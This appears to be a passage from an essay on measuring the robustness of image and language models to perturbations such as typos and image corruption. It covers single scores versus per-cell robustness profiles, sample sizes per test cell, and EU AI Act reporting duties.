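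Wan and Wang reran every combined failure of the two Qwen models, and about 90% failed again. They also reran an equal number of matched combined tests that the models had passed, and 0.3% of these failed for one model and 0.6% for the other. Those rates are comparable to the overall failure rate of about 0.5%, but random variation alone would not make 90% of failures recur. Grading errors explain some of the failures. When the researchers checked 71 by hand, they judged 57 to be clear failures.

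Testing only the strongest settings misses many failures. Among questions that passed all 25 combinations at maximum strength, 14.1% for Qwen2.5-VL and 11.4% for Qwen3-VL failed at some weaker setting. The software generated each strength separately, so a weak setting could misspell an important word that the strongest setting left unchanged. Starting with the combinations that had most often caused other models to fail worked better. With 25 tests per question, this found about 80% of the vulnerable questions, compared with 65% to 68% for starting with the strongest settings and about 43% for picking combinations at random.

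The ranking of Qwen2.5-VL and LLaVA also reverses, like that of GPT-5 and Llama. Qwen2.5-VL answered more of the combined tests correctly than LLaVA (67.3% against 66.6%). But on tests where all four models had handled the clean input and each perturbation alone, LLaVA kept more of its correct answers, by 0.4 points. Image corruption hurt Qwen2.5-VL more than text edits did, while the opposite was true for LLaVA.

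### When one number is enough

A single score makes it easy to compare many models. If its formula is fixed, researchers also can't report only the perturbations their method handles well, which was one of Hendrycks and Dietterich's reasons for building ImageNet-C. And if robustness largely follows ordinary performance, as Ashury-Tahan and colleagues argue, an accuracy test would predict most of it, which could save money.

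The early image results partly support that last argument. In *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Surface Variations* (2018, replaced by their 2019 paper), Hendrycks and Dietterich concluded that gains in accuracy mostly explained the improvement in mCE from AlexNet to ResNet. But in the same paper, DenseNet-121 had a better mCE than ResNet-50 (73.4 against 76.7) even though it made more errors on clean images (25.6% against 23.9%).

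A single robustness number is safe for choosing between two models when one does at least as well in every cell that matters, because the same model then wins under any weighting. For example, ResNet-50 had a lower corruption error than ResNet-18 on all 15 corruptions, and GPT-5's flip rate in arithmetic was equal to or lower than Llama 3.1's under all 13 edits. By contrast, VGG-19 with batch normalisation had a lower mCE than ResNet-18 (81.6 against 84.7) but did worse on glass blur, elastic distortion and pixelation. Someone who expects pixelated images might reasonably choose ResNet-18.

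When results differ across cells, an average can still be a good basis for a decision if its weights match how people will use the system. Hendrycks and Dietterich define corruption robustness as accuracy averaged over corruptions, weighted by how often each occurs in the real world. The mCE uses equal weights as a stand-in for those frequencies, which nobody had measured. Even with the right weights, an average is unsuitable when one type of failure is unacceptable, such as a robot dropping things.

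A single score for many edits can also hide a trade-off that a developer could avoid. In the 2018 paper, Hendrycks and Dietterich removed noise from the pictures before classifying them, and ResNet-50's mCE worsened from 76.7 to 82.1. They suggest that this step slightly blurred pictures with other corruptions, which cancelled its benefit on noisy ones. A developer who saw only the mCE might abandon the method instead of using it just on noisy pictures, as the separate results would support.

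### What to report

I would want a robustness report to contain the following:

- A robustness profile, which is a table of results with one cell for each pair of task and perturbation, with the number of items and a confidence interval in each cell. For the passive voice in pronoun resolution, the interval for Llama's flip rate runs from 22.2% to 40.4% and GPT-5's from 5.1% to 17.0%. These intervals are wide, but they don't overlap.
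- The noise floor for each task, from at least one rerun of the clean items on the same settings.
- Evidence that the right answers are still right. Wan and Wang had two people check 300 edited questions, and both judged that all 300 had kept their meaning. That puts the true share above about 98.7% with 95% confidence, although it covers only the text edits and not the pictures.
- The worst cell, confirmed on new items. The highest of many results is likely to be high partly by luck. If the true flip rate were 8% in each of 34 cells with 100 items, the highest observed rate would still be about 14% on average.
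- Any overall average, with its weights and the reason for them.

### How many items each cell needs

A common goal is to detect a 5-point drop in accuracy. The tester should give the model the same items before and after the edit, since only the items that flip then add noise to the comparison. Let d be the drop and f the flip rate, both written as fractions. To have an 80% chance of detecting the drop, with a 5% risk of a false alarm when there is none, the usual formula is

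n = (1.96·√f + 0.84·√(f − d²))² / d²

| Flip rate | Items needed to detect a 5-point drop |
|---|---|
| 5% (every flip is from right to wrong) | 155 |
| 10% | 312 |
| 20% | 626 |
| 30% | 939 |

About 300 items per cell is therefore a reasonable minimum for a fairly stable model, and a noisy model needs two or three times as many. With 100 items and a flip rate of 10%, a tester could reliably detect only drops of about 9 points or more. Using different items before and after the edit would be wasteful, because distinguishing 80% from 75% would then take about 1,100 items in each group.

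Showing that the damage depends on the combination of task and edit takes more data. Testing whether switching from typos to shuffling lowers the score by 5 points more on one task than on another takes about 630 items per task, if the two edits give different scores on 10% of items in each task. Checking many cells also produces false alarms. If no edit had any effect, two or three cells in a table of 52 would still look significant at the 5% level by chance. Correcting for this, so that the risk of even one false alarm stays below 5%, roughly doubles the number of items needed.

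A table with 52 cells and 312 items per cell needs 16,224 edited inputs per model. Most developers can afford to run them, but checking them by hand is harder. Otmakhova and colleagues had four people judge each edited item in their classification tasks, and kept only 70% to 90% of items for most edits. A tester with a limited budget could try every edit on a small sample first, then use all 312 items only where the damage looks large or matters for the intended use.

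### What EU law requires

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to reach an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Under that article, providers must declare the system's accuracy and the metrics behind it in the instructions for use, but not a robustness score. Article 13 requires the instructions to also give the level of robustness that the provider tested and that users can expect, along with any known or foreseeable circumstances that could affect it. A robustness profile would list many of those circumstances, which an average would omit.

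According to the *National Law Review* (2026), an amendment that entered into force in July 2026 moved the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The earlier date applies to systems with uses listed in the Act, such as hiring, and the later one applies to AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules.
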